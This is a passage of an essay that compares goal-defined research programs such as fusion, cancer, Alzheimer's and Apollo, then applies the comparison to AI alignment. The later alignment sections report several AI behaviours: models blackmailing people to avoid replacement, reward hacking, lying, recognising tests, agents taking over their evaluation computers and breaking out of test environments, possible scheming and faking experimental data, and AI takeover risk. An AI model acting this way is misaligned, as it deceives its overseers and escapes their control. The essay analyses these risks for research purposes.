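Vaccination is an awkward success for the finalization thesis. In 1796 Edward Jenner, an English country doctor, acted on a folk belief that milkmaids who caught cowpox were safe from smallpox. He infected an eight-year-old boy with cowpox, later exposed him to smallpox, and saw that he didn't fall ill. Nobody knew that viruses existed, and there was no science of immunity to mature. Sarewitz and Nelson cite this history in support of their rules, since the vaccine came from trial and error and later research improved it. Jenner also had an earlier technique to improve. Doctors were already giving people mild smallpox on purpose, which protected the survivors but killed perhaps one or two in a hundred. He was replacing a dangerous ingredient in a procedure that already worked, and he could check the result within weeks. (No ethics committee would now allow the test.)

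The science behind the atomic bomb was only partly finished when the Manhattan Project began, although commentators often explain both it and Apollo as engineering built on finished science, as Fabius Maximus' blog post *Summary* (2010) does. When Roosevelt gave his approval, fission was three years old, chemists had first identified plutonium only in early 1941, and nobody had ever built a reactor, so there was no standard technical core to improve. But physicists could measure certain quantities, including *k*, directly without a complete theory of the nucleus. AlphaFold 2 fits the finished-science explanation even less well. DeepMind trained it on examples to predict the shapes of proteins, and biochemists still can't fully explain how a protein finds its shape.

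Apollo fits the idea of mature science better, but the work behind it took longer than eight years. Wernher von Braun, who led the team that built the Saturn rockets, had developed the V-2 missile for the German army, and it first flew successfully in 1942, 27 years before the Moon landing. Rockets built as nuclear missiles carried the first American astronauts into orbit. The Air Force had ordered early work on the F-1, the engine that lifted the Saturn V, before NASA existed, and the laboratory that designed Apollo's guidance system had already designed one for the Navy's Polaris missile. Military budgets paid for most of this, so the $98 billion doesn't include that spending.

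Rocket engineers also faced a problem that Newton's laws couldn't solve. The burning fuel in the F-1 engine could start to oscillate violently and destroy the engine, and no theory predicted when. Engineers set off small bombs inside running engines, watched whether the flame settled down, and changed the plate that sprayed in the fuel until the flame always did. This took about 2,000 full-size tests. Farber and Pinkel made progress on leukaemia in the same way, by trying things on a problem where the results were quick and unmistakable.

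The success of COVID-19 vaccines does not mean that money and a clear test are enough to produce a vaccine for every virus. In April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, said she hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years, but more than forty years later none has been licensed. Pielke's *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix* recommends the three rules for judging when technology can solve a problem, and an AIDS vaccine seemed to meet them as well as a COVID-19 vaccine did. It would prevent infection directly, a blood test shows who is infected, and vaccine makers had almost two centuries of experience. But most people who catch COVID-19 recover, so researchers knew that the immune system can defeat the virus and that a vaccine had only to prepare it. Almost nobody's immune system clears HIV, which hides inside the cells that should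 fight it and mutates faster than antibodies can follow.

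## Is the fixed goal to blame, or difficulty, money or slow feedback?

The searches for a COVID-19 vaccine and an AIDS vaccine had the same kind of fixed goal, so the goal can't explain why only one of them succeeded. Fusion, cancer and Alzheimer's disease offer no comparison this clear, because researchers on all three faced a fixed goal, hard science and slow feedback together. Fusion researchers were also short of money. Any of these could have caused the delays.

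### How hard problems become missions

Fusion, cancer and Alzheimer's are a biased sample of goal-defined fields. People remember the goals that stay out of reach, and governments rarely start a national program for a problem that ordinary research is about to solve. In 1955 a committee led by Cyril Long, the dean of Yale's medical school, reviewed the NIH's practice of naming its institutes after diseases. According to Sampat's *Taking Stock*, a review of the agency's history and of economists' research on it, the committee noted that a common defence of this practice was that Congress and the public were more willing to pay for research on diseases "for which no cure is known". By that logic, the diseases that doctors had already failed to cure were the most likely to get an institute.

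NIH staff choose smaller targets in a similar way. Most grant applicants propose their own topics, but the agency also issues targeted calls, which set money aside for a subject it picks. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied these calls and estimated what it costs to make scientists change direction. Staff told Myers that they often used the calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency had no active grants. Scientists may have neglected such an area unfairly, or they may have looked at it and seen no way to make progress. Lobbying by disease groups also influences the calls and tends to favour diseases where the science is promising, so the calls don't always favour harder problems.

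The model of problem choice shows how badly selection can distort a comparison. Take a large number of important problems with the model's spread of difficulty, from 1 to 10,000 researcher-years. Scientists spend up to 100 researcher-years on each and solve half of them, typically after 10. The government makes missions of the other half, which typically need 1,000 researcher-years in total, or 900 more. Suppose the missions halve the remaining effort to 450. The mission problems still typically take about 550 researcher-years, 55 times as many as the problems solved without missions. An observer who compared the two groups would conclude that missions slow research down, even though they sped it up.

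### Seven programs side by side

The table compares seven programs with fixed goals. The three slow ones come first.

| Program | Theory at the start | Feedback time | Necessary parts | Routes tried | Money against plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | Basic equations known, but not how fast heat would leak | Often a decade or more per large machine | Many, including confinement, wall materials and the blanket | Five in the 1960s, later mostly the tokamak | About 42 percent of the 1979 plan |
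| Cancer | No human cancer gene known | Weeks for leukaemia, years for most tumours | Different for each cancer | Many | Federal institute's budget more than tripled in six years |
| Alzheimer's disease | Main proteins known, their role disputed | 18 months or more per large trial | Unknown | Many, but nearly half the compounds aimed at amyloid | Public funding rose almost ninefold after 2011 |
| Atomic bomb | Fission discovered three years earlier | Weeks or months per test pile | Two main ones: explosive material and a way to set it off | Four ways to make the material, two bomb designs | About 15 times the first estimate |
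| Moon landing | Newton's laws | Days after each flight | Many, tested in turn | Several compared on paper, one chosen | Enough to meet the deadline |
| COVID-19 vaccine | Target protein known from related viruses | Under four months for the first main trial | A vaccine, a trial and enough doses | Six vaccines of three types | Government paid for doses before trials ended |
| Protein shapes | Sequence known to fix the shape, with no way to calculate it | At once on known proteins, every two years on new ones | One | Many competing teams | No overall plan |

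Funding doesn't distinguish the slow programs from the fast ones as well as Dean's account of fusion suggests. Fusion funding fell far short of its plan, but cancer and Alzheimer's researchers received large increases and still took decades. The state of the theory doesn't distinguish them well either, because the science behind the atomic bomb was three years old when its designers began, and nobody could calculate a protein's shape. Apollo also had at least as many necessary parts as most of the slow programs, and fusion researchers tried as many routes as the Manhattan Project did.

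Of the three explanations, slow feedback fits the cases best. Researchers in the fast programs could learn within days or months whether an attempt had worked, while most researchers in the slow programs waited years. Childhood leukaemia, the part of cancer research with the quickest feedback, was also among the first to succeed. But quick feedback does not guarantee quick progress. Protein prediction teams had it for 24 years before their first big improvement.

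Seven cases can't settle much. A factor that has nothing to do with speed, and marks three of the seven programs at random, would mark exactly the three slow ones 1 time in 35. With five such factors, the chance that at least one fits perfectly is about 13 percent. The real chance of a misleading fit is higher, because anybody who fills in a table like this already knows which programs succeeded. All seven programs had fixed goals, so comparing them can suggest why some did better than others, but not how much a fixed goal hinders research. Measuring that requires studies in which the goal or researchers' freedom to choose varies.

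### What slow feedback does

If each attempt at a problem has a one-in-ten chance of working, researchers who try one after another need ten attempts on average. That takes about ten weeks if each attempt lasts a week, and 15 years if each lasts 18 months. Running ten trials at once would give them a 65 percent chance of at least one success in the first 18 months, so money can partly make up for slow feedback. But they pay for all ten, and they can't use the result of one trial to design the next.

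Slow feedback also changes which problems people choose. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) looked for this effect in cancer drug research in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* Regulators usually want proof that a cancer drug lengthens life, so a trial takes longer when the patients would survive longer anyway. The economists give the example of two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A company paid for a 3-year trial in men whose cancer had spread to distant organs, while the National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial in men whose cancer had not spread. American patents last 20 years, and drug companies usually file them early, so a company that patented a drug just before an 18-year trial would have about two years left to sell it without competition.

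Budish and colleagues matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival data for each stage of each cancer. About 70 percent of patients with localised tumours survive five years, and the registry listed just over 6,000 trials open to them. About 10 percent of patients with metastatic cancer, which has spread to distant organs, survive that long, and nearly 12,000 trials were open to them. More than 17,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had come back, and fewer than 500 aimed to prevent cancer. Adjusting for the years of life lost at each stage changed the pattern very little.

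Budish and colleagues tested whether early cancers attract fewer trials because scientists have fewer good ideas for treating them. They used leukaemias and lymphomas, for which regulators routinely accept a *surrogate endpoint*, an early sign that a drug will probably lengthen life. For these cancers the sign is a blood count, so a trial need not last many years even if the patients will live that long. Among these cancers, those with longer survival did not have fewer trials. *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (American Economic Association, 2015) describes a matching pattern in patients' survival. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved for both the milder and the deadlier leukaemias and lymphomas, while for other cancers the gains came mainly in the deadliest.

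The researchers also found that as patients' survival time increased, the number of privately funded trials fell more steeply than the number of publicly funded ones. All six drugs that regulators had approved to prevent cancer either relied on surrogate endpoints or were tested in publicly funded trials. Budish and colleagues estimated that American patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long trials.

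This is the best evidence on any of the rival explanations, because the feedback time varies while the goal, treating cancer, stays the same. But blood cancers differ from solid tumours in other ways. Doctors can sample them at any time, which may have made good drugs easier to find as well as quicker to test. Surrogates also have drawbacks. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* points out that it takes many trials to prove that a surrogate predicts survival, which uses up some of the time it saves. A fast surrogate can also mislead researchers, as amyloid did in Alzheimer's disease.

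The companies were free to choose among cancer patients, and many chose those whose trials would end soonest. More recent trials follow a similar pattern. *Randomized Controlled Trials in Lung, Gastrointestinal, and Breast Cancers* surveyed published trials and found that industry had funded 75 percent, and that two-thirds enrolled patients whose treatment was palliative, meaning that their doctors did not expect to cure them. Researchers who are free to choose their problems can get quick results by avoiding the slow ones. People whose goal is to prevent lung cancer can't, so a fixed goal can commit a field to slow feedback as well as to hard problems.

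### The price of changing a scientist's topic

A mission needs researchers, and many of them must leave other work to join it. Myers measured how reluctant they are, using targeted NIH calls for grant applications. A typical call sets aside $2–3 million for a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children. An algorithm scored how similar each call was to each scientist's earlier papers, giving more weight to rare shared terms. Myers then used scientists' decisions on whether to apply to estimate how much more grant money it takes to draw them further from their usual work, accounting for how many competitors each could expect.

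Changing a scientist's direction by one standard deviation took a fourfold rise in expected funding, or about $1 million more a year, according to the abstract of a draft by Myers reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). One standard deviation is a small change. Suppose a virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. On the scale in Myers's appendix, one standard deviation is roughly the difference between moving on to a dengue vaccine and moving on to a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. In a later summary, Myers estimated that a 30 percent change of topic would cost about $4 million, more than a typical call for proposals awards in total.

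Scientists' decisions to apply depended far more on how similar their research was to the funding call than on money. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being among the 1 percent of scientists closest to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile of similarity.

Myers tested whether the money changed what scientists did by comparing applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated budget limits at the NIH. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the subject of the funding call. Both effects faded after four or five years. So a government can fund a few years' work on its chosen problem, but it must keep paying if it wants scientists to stay on it.

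These switching costs probably also keep people on a failing route. A biochemist who has studied amyloid for twenty years is as specialised as the virologist, and would presumably want a lot of money to switch to the immune system. If so, switching costs could explain why effort has spread slowly across Alzheimer's hypotheses, even without a conspiracy of reviewers.

Targeted research may still be good value. Myers's 2018 draft called the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research "quite similar", and the published abstract suggests that more productive applicants may more than offset the extra cost. Sampat notes that the targeted grants' advantage disappears after adjusting for the recipient and field. On these measures, scientists seem to be about as productive on a topic the agency has chosen as they would be otherwise. But most of them were already working on similar topics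 when they applied, so we can learn little from the comparison about people a mission recruits from distant fields.

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, studied larger moves. Across millions of papers and patents, they found that the impact of new work falls steeply as researchers move further from their earlier work. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026), a study of biomedical publications, concludes that a funder who wants more work on a topic should pay the people already working on it. That advice suits a mission with a large existing field, such as cancer in 1971, but doesn't help a new field, which has few people to pay. Neither study compares missions directly with free research, and a scientist who changes topic out of curiosity may lose as much impact as one who does it for a grant.

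### Freedom to change course

The best-known evidence for giving scientists freedom comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity that funds individual biologists and lets them change projects. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 who had won similar early-career prizes and relied on NIH grants, which are shorter and fund a project agreed in advance. They weighted the comparison group to match the HHMI scientists' earlier records, and measured how each scientist's output changed over time.

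Azoulay and colleagues found that HHMI's scientists published 39 percent more papers than expected from the comparison, and 96 percent more papers that ranked in the most-cited 1 percent. The scientists also published 35 percent more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. Both increases fit the expectation that people who can take risks should have more successes and more failures.

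HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, though, and its committees may have spotted promise that doesn't show up in publication records. HHMI also gave its scientists longer funding, more detailed feedback and less paperwork, so freedom to change course may explain only part of the effect. Nintil's blog post *hhmi and nih* calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and doubts that a program for a narrow elite could work on a large scale, a doubt Azoulay shares.

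The NIH scientists had mostly chosen their own projects but lacked the freedom to drop one halfway through, so this comparison, too, is about something other than fixed goals. A cancer agency could give its researchers that freedom and still count only better treatment as success. The HHMI result is therefore a reason to manage a goal-defined field loosely, but much weaker evidence that having a goal is harmful.

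### Open calls against targeted ones

Few researchers have directly compared targeted and open funding. Sampat and two colleagues found no systematic difference between NIH grants that began as targeted calls and other NIH grants in how likely they were to lead to patents. *People, Places & Things*, a 2026 study of research missions, counted patterns in the links between funders, projects, papers and patents. None differed significantly between targeted and open calls, but the comparison included only three open calls, so it could have missed a large effect.

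Sampat also reports that an extra $10 million of NIH funding led to about 2.3 more private patents, with roughly half of the effect in diseases outside the main area of the institute that paid. A disease program judged only by its own disease would therefore get credit for about half of what it produced. Still, the other half of the benefit was within the institute's main area, which is a large share for a system that mostly lets scientists choose their topics.

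All these studies concern single grants or careers. The evidence is thinnest on whether a goal slows a whole field over decades, which is the question for fusion and Alzheimer's. Sampat found only limited empirical work on large targeted programs and named the War on Cancer as one of the gaps.

### Does the goal slow research or only mark hard problems?

One argument for blaming the goal is that it limits which problems researchers can choose. *A Quest for Knowledge*, an economic model of how researchers pick questions, starts from the biologist Peter Medawar's remark that good scientists study "the most important problems they think they can solve". Judging which problems those are is a large part of a scientist's skill, and the answer changes as knowledge grows. People with a fixed target can use that skill only on the parts of one problem. Cassius Van Slyke, who ran the first NIH grants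 program, made a similar complaint about wartime medicine in 1946. He said researchers had passed over "promising bypaths" to reach their objectives quickly, and he thought such bypaths often lead to more important findings than the main road does.

The evidence for this view includes the HHMI scientists' extra successes, the high price that Myers's scientists put on their own topics, and the cancer virus program, whose most valuable discovery was not on its flow chart. The view also explains why Apollo was fast, since NASA's goal happened to be a problem that engineers already thought they could solve.

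However, almost all of that evidence counts discoveries of any kind. HHMI's scientists wrote more highly cited papers, but nobody had asked them to cure a particular disease, so we can't tell from their record whether working freely would have helped them cure one sooner. Van Slyke was also advertising a grants program that promised scientists independence.

People who think a fixed goal is a sign of a hard problem, not a cause of slow progress, can point to differences between cancers. Researchers on childhood leukaemia and pancreatic cancer worked under the same Act and institute, and both groups wanted a cure. Only the leukaemia researchers largely succeeded, so something other than the goal must explain the difference.

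Hard problems stay unsolved in exploratory fields too. Physicists have been trying since 1986 to explain why high-temperature superconductors work, and they still have no agreed theory. People don't consider solid-state physics a slow field, because its researchers have made many other discoveries in that time. If governments had founded a field in 1987 to explain these superconductors, and judged it only by whether it produced a theory, it would look as stuck as Alzheimer's research did in 2012.

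That example suggests the two sides are partly talking about different quantities. A fixed goal lowers the rate at which a field accumulates successes, because its members can't count the easier ones they could have pursued instead. That doesn't mean the goal delays the solution of the problem itself. Difficulty and slow feedback explain the long waits for a fusion plant and an Alzheimer's drug at least as well, and the studies of NIH grants show no sign that a prescribed topic makes scientists much less productive. The goal probably explains much of why these fields look slow beside molecular biology, but less of why their problems have taken so long.

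### An observation that would separate the explanations

A fair test would compare similar subproblems inside and outside a mission and count the researcher-years each took. If a fixed goal slows research, the subproblems inside the mission should take more. If goals are only set for harder problems and don't affect the speed of research, equally hard subproblems should take about the same effort inside and outside. If a goal focuses effort usefully, the ones inside should take less.

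Comparing problems of similar difficulty matters more than collecting many cases. Suppose that a fixed goal doubles the work a problem needs, and that problems vary in difficulty as widely as in the model. A researcher would then need about 230 problems inside missions and 230 outside to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the doubling. If the problems within each comparison differed in difficulty by no more than a factor of ten, about 15 of each would be enough.

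Sampat suggests that several NIH institutes may serve as natural experiments, because Congress created them over the objections of the agency's leaders, and lobbying rather than scientific promise decided when they began. James Shannon, a former NIH director, fought hard against new institutes, but Congress created one for eye diseases in 1968. It did not create one for deafness until 1988. Biologists use much the same methods to look for the genes behind inherited blindness and inherited deafness. They find affected families, trace the gene through them and check that the mutation damages the protein. In both fields, they learn fairly quickly whether they have the right gene.

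An institute brings money along with its goal, so the comparison would have to count researcher-years rather than calendar years. It would also have to include abandoned searches, because researchers outside a mission can drop a gene that proves too hard to find and publish on another one. Counting only finished searches would make them look faster than they were.

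## Is alignment defined by a goal in the same way?

Alignment is too young for a test like the one on inherited blindness and deafness, because researchers have solved few of its subproblems and don't agree on what those subproblems are. People who predict how fast alignment will progress have mostly based their arguments on the field's age and size.

Optimists about alignment point out that few people have worked on it. In the early 2020s about 150 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, the field that includes alignment, and ten years earlier the number was closer to five. They argue that slow progress by such a small group is weak evidence that the problem is hard. They add that a breakthrough can be close without anyone knowing it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright thought people would not fly for fifty years, but he and his brother flew in 1903. However, breakthroughs in AI capabilities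 are just as hard to foresee, and they could arrive before the ones that alignment researchers need.

A more careful version counts work instead of years. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), a long online essay, uses a scale of difficulty drawn up by Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. Its five marks are trivial, the steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. (P versus NP is a famous open question in mathematics, about whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check.) The essay estimates how much work people put into the three middle examples:

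| Problem | Person-years of work | Period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | About 1700 to 1900 | Reasonably safe engines |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 1903 to 1972 | Six Moon landings |
| P versus NP | 3,000–6,000 so far | Since 1971 | Unsolved |
| AI safety and alignment | 3,600–27,000 so far | Since 2001 | Unsolved |

These figures are very rough, because they come from AI models asked for estimates, and the models disagreed. According to the essay, alignment is probably harder than steam-engine safety and easier than Apollo, and researchers are perhaps 10 to 20 percent done. If they have put in 10,000 person-years, the middle of the range, another 40,000 to 90,000 remain. Even a field of 5,000 people would need 8 to 18 years, and according to the essay, researchers probably won't finish in time.

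The table gives reasons for both hope and pessimism. By the essay's estimate, rocketry had absorbed 27,000 person-years by about 1954, when most informed observers thought a Moon landing was decades away. The landing came 15 years later, but more than 99 percent of the work remained in 1954. Boiler inspectors account for most of the steam-engine total. Without them, it falls to between 2,600 and 9,500 person-years, so alignment researchers may already have done as much research as the people who made steam engines safe.

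One reader of *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* replied that a year of research achieves more now than in the 1800s, because tools are better and results spread faster. That is plausible for experiments on AI models, which are often cheap and quick. For research in general, it conflicts with the decline in productivity that Bloom and colleagues reported.

### No agreed finish line

Like fusion researchers, people who work on alignment can't replace their goal with an easier one. Even if they discover a cheaper way to train a model, or a good theory of why neural networks learn, AI systems may still not do what people intend.

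Alignment researchers disagree about what would count as success, whereas everybody would recognise a working fusion plant. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith counts the problem as solved only if people can get a significant share of the benefits of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from superintelligent agents themselves. A world that stayed safe by never building such agents would not meet his definition. *AI risk intro 2*, an overview of the field, says there is no consensus on how to tackle the problem, or even on which parts of it matter most.

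Some people doubt that alignment is a problem that can be solved. *Why "Solving Alignment" Is Likely a Category Mistake* points out that an AI system could be aligned to users, shareholders, democratic majorities or developers, who want different things and change their minds. The essay compares alignment to running an economy, where central banks keep making adjustments and nobody expects a final solution. A commenter objected that a system able to make all those adjustments well would be a solution. The essay's argument is stronger against the aim of making AI serve humanity as a whole than against the narrower aim of making systems do what their developers and users intend, though developers and users can also conflict.

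The target also changes as AI improves, whereas John Lawson's conditions for a fusion reactor are the same today as in 1955. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not fast enough to keep up with the higher stakes. A fault that was harmless when a model only answered questions can be serious once companies let it run their software.

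Alignment researchers also don't set their own deadline, because their methods have to be ready when AI developers build systems that need them. If a fusion program runs late, the world still has its existing power stations. Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the main ways of training chatbots, said in Toronto in November 2026 that there was no evidence AI progress would slow in the next four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). The Manhattan Project's scientists also feared that others would build a bomb first, but unlike alignment researchers, they knew what they had to build.

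A fusion company can't sell electricity until it has a working plant, but AI companies can sell useful products without solving alignment. *AI risk intro 2* warns that commercial pressure may therefore not force them to solve it until it is too late.

### Defining the field by its methods

*Defining alignment research* (2024), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, proposes a definition that doesn't depend on outcomes. People usually call work alignment research if it helps make AI systems more aligned, and capabilities research if it helps make them more capable. Ngo thinks it is very hard to sort research this way, because discoveries have effects that nobody foresaw. For example, Darwin's study of barnacles and finches led him to principles that govern all life. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which developers train a model towards answers that people rate highly, made language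 models more obedient but also better at carrying out tasks. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Those who think alignment is very hard tend to regard most existing work as useless or even harmful.

Ngo would instead define alignment research by two features of its approach: a focus on a system's worst behaviour, which may be very rare, rather than its average performance, and an attempt to understand what goes on inside the system rather than only how it behaves. Agent foundations (the mathematical study of what it is to pursue goals) has both features, while scaling (training larger models on more data) has neither.

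Under that definition, a new insight into how neural networks work could count as success even if nobody could say how it helps. Alignment would move towards the exploratory end of the scale and regain some of its returns to youth. Ngo also expects the change to produce better science, because he thinks interest in a subject for its own sake is one of the best predictors of who makes the most important breakthroughs. He would rather see a team that studies the inner workings of models hire someone fascinated by neural networks than someone who cares deeply about AI going well but finds them dull. Polanyi similarly argued for letting scientists follow the problems that excite them.

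Several commenters on Ngo's post wanted to keep defining alignment research by its goal. One proposed that it is work aimed primarily at making AI systems aligned, and classed research done purely out of curiosity about neural networks as basic science. Another disagreed with Ngo about Olah, whose research on the inner workings of neural networks hasn't yet been put to the test. Ngo had cited Olah as someone who has done more for alignment than almost anyone, but the commenter called his work "approximately irrelevant to alignment" and attributed this to his motives.

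*Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) warns that the field is already shifting towards tractable problems. "Alignment" once meant learning to build minds that would remain safe even if they became far more capable than people. AI companies now often use it for systems that do roughly what users ask. This easier work suits companies' existing skills, gives quick experimental results, improves products and is simpler for funders to judge. The post's guess is that only some tens of people work on the main obstacles to the harder task.

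That describes well how researchers choose problems when some are much easier than others, but it counts only partly against Ngo. Naming the field after its goal didn't prevent the drift. His definition would also exclude much of the product work, which aims at good behaviour on average. The risk in his approach is that researchers could pursue the most interesting questions about neural networks and not reach the necessary ones in time.

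### Systems that people can check and systems they can't

Much of the disagreement comes from using "alignment" for two goals, aligning systems whose work people can check and aligning systems whose work they can't. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads the team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment methods, separates the two by whether people have *ground truth*, a reliable way to tell whether a system behaved well. When people can read a record of what a model did and see the fault, they can change its training and check again. If alignment required only this, he would put it at the steam-engine level on Olah's scale.

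If a system were much smarter than its overseers, developers could no longer reliably tell whether a training method had worked. They would have to "one-shot" the problem by choosing a method they trust beforehand.

Which group a system belongs to depends on more than its capability. BetaKit reports a surge of AI-driven advances in mathematics in October 2026, which Christiano thinks surpassed those of the previous decade. A mathematician can check a proof that she could never have found, but it is much harder to check whether a ten-year business plan, written by a system that understands markets better than anyone, serves the company that asked for it.

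Alignment is closer to the middle of the scale than fusion is, because the first goal is valuable in itself. A model that stops deceiving its users is an improvement today, whatever happens later. Cancer researchers also gained from partial success. But a superintelligent system that escaped human control could undo everything researchers had achieved with earlier systems, whereas failing to cure pancreatic cancer doesn't undo the cure for leukaemia.

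### How well are current systems aligned?

The news about the first goal was good at the start of 2026. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, describes the test he considers the best available. An AI agent receives a scenario, such as a threat to shut a model down, and tries to provoke the model into misbehaving. A second AI model judges the result. On this test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5 did better still in November. Several earlier models would blackmail people to avoid being replaced. After Anthropic added some training data to address this, the behaviour fell to essentially zero and had stayed there when Leike was writing.

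The developers found out within months, and in some cases weeks, whether these changes worked, compared with 18 months for a large trial of an Alzheimer's drug. They also dealt quickly with one threat to the measurement, which is that a model may behave well only because it recognises a test. Anthropic found a set of training data that was making Opus 4.5 much more likely to notice when it was being tested. After the company removed the data, the model noticed tests less often and misbehaved less.

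Anthropic was evaluating its own products, though, and an auditing agent can find only the faults it provokes. Leike calls the method "very imperfect". Barak lists several faults that developers had still not fixed in March 2026, including dishonesty and *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by cheating on the task.

By November the evidence looked worse. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, said that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and he thinks none of the proposed fixes is reliable yet. His main example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation.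 TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) also mentions reports of models that broke out of their test environments and hacked into real companies.

Leike's results and Christiano's examples don't directly contradict each other, because Leike was reporting mainly on Anthropic's models in invented scenarios, while the agents in the Hugging Face attack were OpenAI's and had a real network to explore. But the attack shows that developers can make quick progress on a test while models still fail seriously outside it, just as Alzheimer's patients' amyloid scans improved while their memories did not. The first goal looks reachable by trial and error, but developers have not reached it.

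### Will the methods carry over?

Optimists think that success with current systems will extend to more capable ones. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso gives two reasons. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they pick up an understanding of human values before anyone tries to teach it. AI has also improved smoothly, and he expects no new model to get far enough ahead to seize control, so people can learn from many failures. He left his job in AI safety because he saw no point in more speculative work. David Dalrymple, a director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent.

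Barak adds that models don't yet seem to scheme or collude much, so developers can use some models to monitor others. He thinks this has let alignment keep improving even after AI passed the point where humans could supervise it reliably and at scale. He also says that if models started scheming, even measuring their alignment would be hard.

Hubinger has doubts partly because the models that misbehaved in tests were easy to catch, since they wrote their bad intentions down in their reasoning. More capable models may hide them better. He worries most about training models on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business for profit. This rewards gathering money and influence, and could produce a system with aims of its own that behaves well until it no longer has to. In early 2024 he gave this a 20 to 25 percent chance of being catastrophic. In late 2025 he thought developers had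 barely encountered this problem, so their success until then was little evidence against it.

*Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* argues that experiments on a system more capable than people may be unreliable, because the system may know about the experiment and fake the data. Fusion researchers don't have this problem, since plasma doesn't try to mislead them.

Leike accepts much of this. He writes that developers are still working "on easy mode", and that beyond it, improving a model would feel like working towards a score that they can't inspect or fully trust. His team spent much of 2025 on ways to supervise tasks with no clear right answer, but made little progress. His optimism depends on reaching the harder systems in small steps, with AI doing much of the research.

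The dispute is therefore largely about whether people will keep noticing failures while they can still be repaired. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers build 20 more generations of AI, and each has a 2 percent chance of containing a dangerous flaw:

- If nobody can detect the flaws, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33 percent.
- If developers catch and repair nine flaws in ten, it is 1 − 0.998²⁰, or about 4 percent.

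Optimists expect something like the second case. Pessimists think that as systems improve, a smaller share of flaws will be caught and each flaw will matter more. Each side can find support in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could investigate it and change its methods afterwards, so it was the kind of survivable failure that Garriga-Alonso expects. But the agents had already taken over the machines meant to test them. Christiano thinks the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not see people as obstacles or aim for full control.

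### Scoring both goals on the three rules

Sarewitz and Nelson's rules for technological fixes, which separated vaccines from reading lessons, also separate the two halves of alignment.

| Rule | Systems people can check | Systems they can't |
|---|---|---|
| The technology itself carries the solution | Mostly | Unknown |
| People can judge the result by clear criteria | Partly | No |
| Researchers can improve a standard core that already exists | Yes | Disputed |

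On the first rule, a trained model is more like a vaccine than a reading lesson. Anthropic can change a model's training once, and every copy carries the change, regardless of how well the customer's office is run. The protection isn't permanent, though. Leike notes that it would be fairly easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as capable. For superintelligent systems, nobody knows which technology would contain the solution. One commenter on *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* argued that how well aligned a system must be depends on what governments do, such as whether they prevent people from building dangerous AI, which would put part of the solution outside the technology.

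The second rule separates the two halves most sharply. Anyone who reads the record can usually see whether a model blackmailed somebody, though it is harder to agree on whether an answer was flattery or tact. Even the best measures fall short for systems that people can't check. Leike lists *performance gap recovered* as the measure for several areas of research on supervising stronger models. Suppose a weak model answers 60 percent of questions correctly, and a strong model trained on the right answers gets 80 percent. If the strong model gets 75 percent after learning only from the weak one, the method has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or three-quarters of the gap. Researchers can calculate this only when they know the right answers, so they have to hope that a method that works on those questions will also work on questions whose answers nobody knows.

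Whether the harder half meets the third rule depends on whether current methods will carry over to superintelligence, which is disputed. Developers have a standard way to train and test models, and they improve it with each release. If these methods carry over, the field has a core to build on, as vaccine makers did. If they don't, the harder half may need ideas that few people are working on, and it would be closer to P versus NP on Olah's scale.

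Sarewitz and Nelson advised against promising quick results on problems that fail their test. A government could have followed that advice on Alzheimer's disease by not setting a target date. The advice is harder to follow for superintelligence, because Christiano thinks there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

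## What should alignment researchers and funders conclude?

Christiano's warning makes the choice of research urgent, but what to work on depends on where people think the difficulty of alignment lies. Some think they already know the hard part and want researchers to work on it directly. Others doubt that anyone can do that yet, and would rather understand neural networks first or make measurable progress on nearby problems.

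### Attacking the hard part directly

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks most of his colleagues are working on the wrong problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, which he calls a postmortem, he compares them to a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

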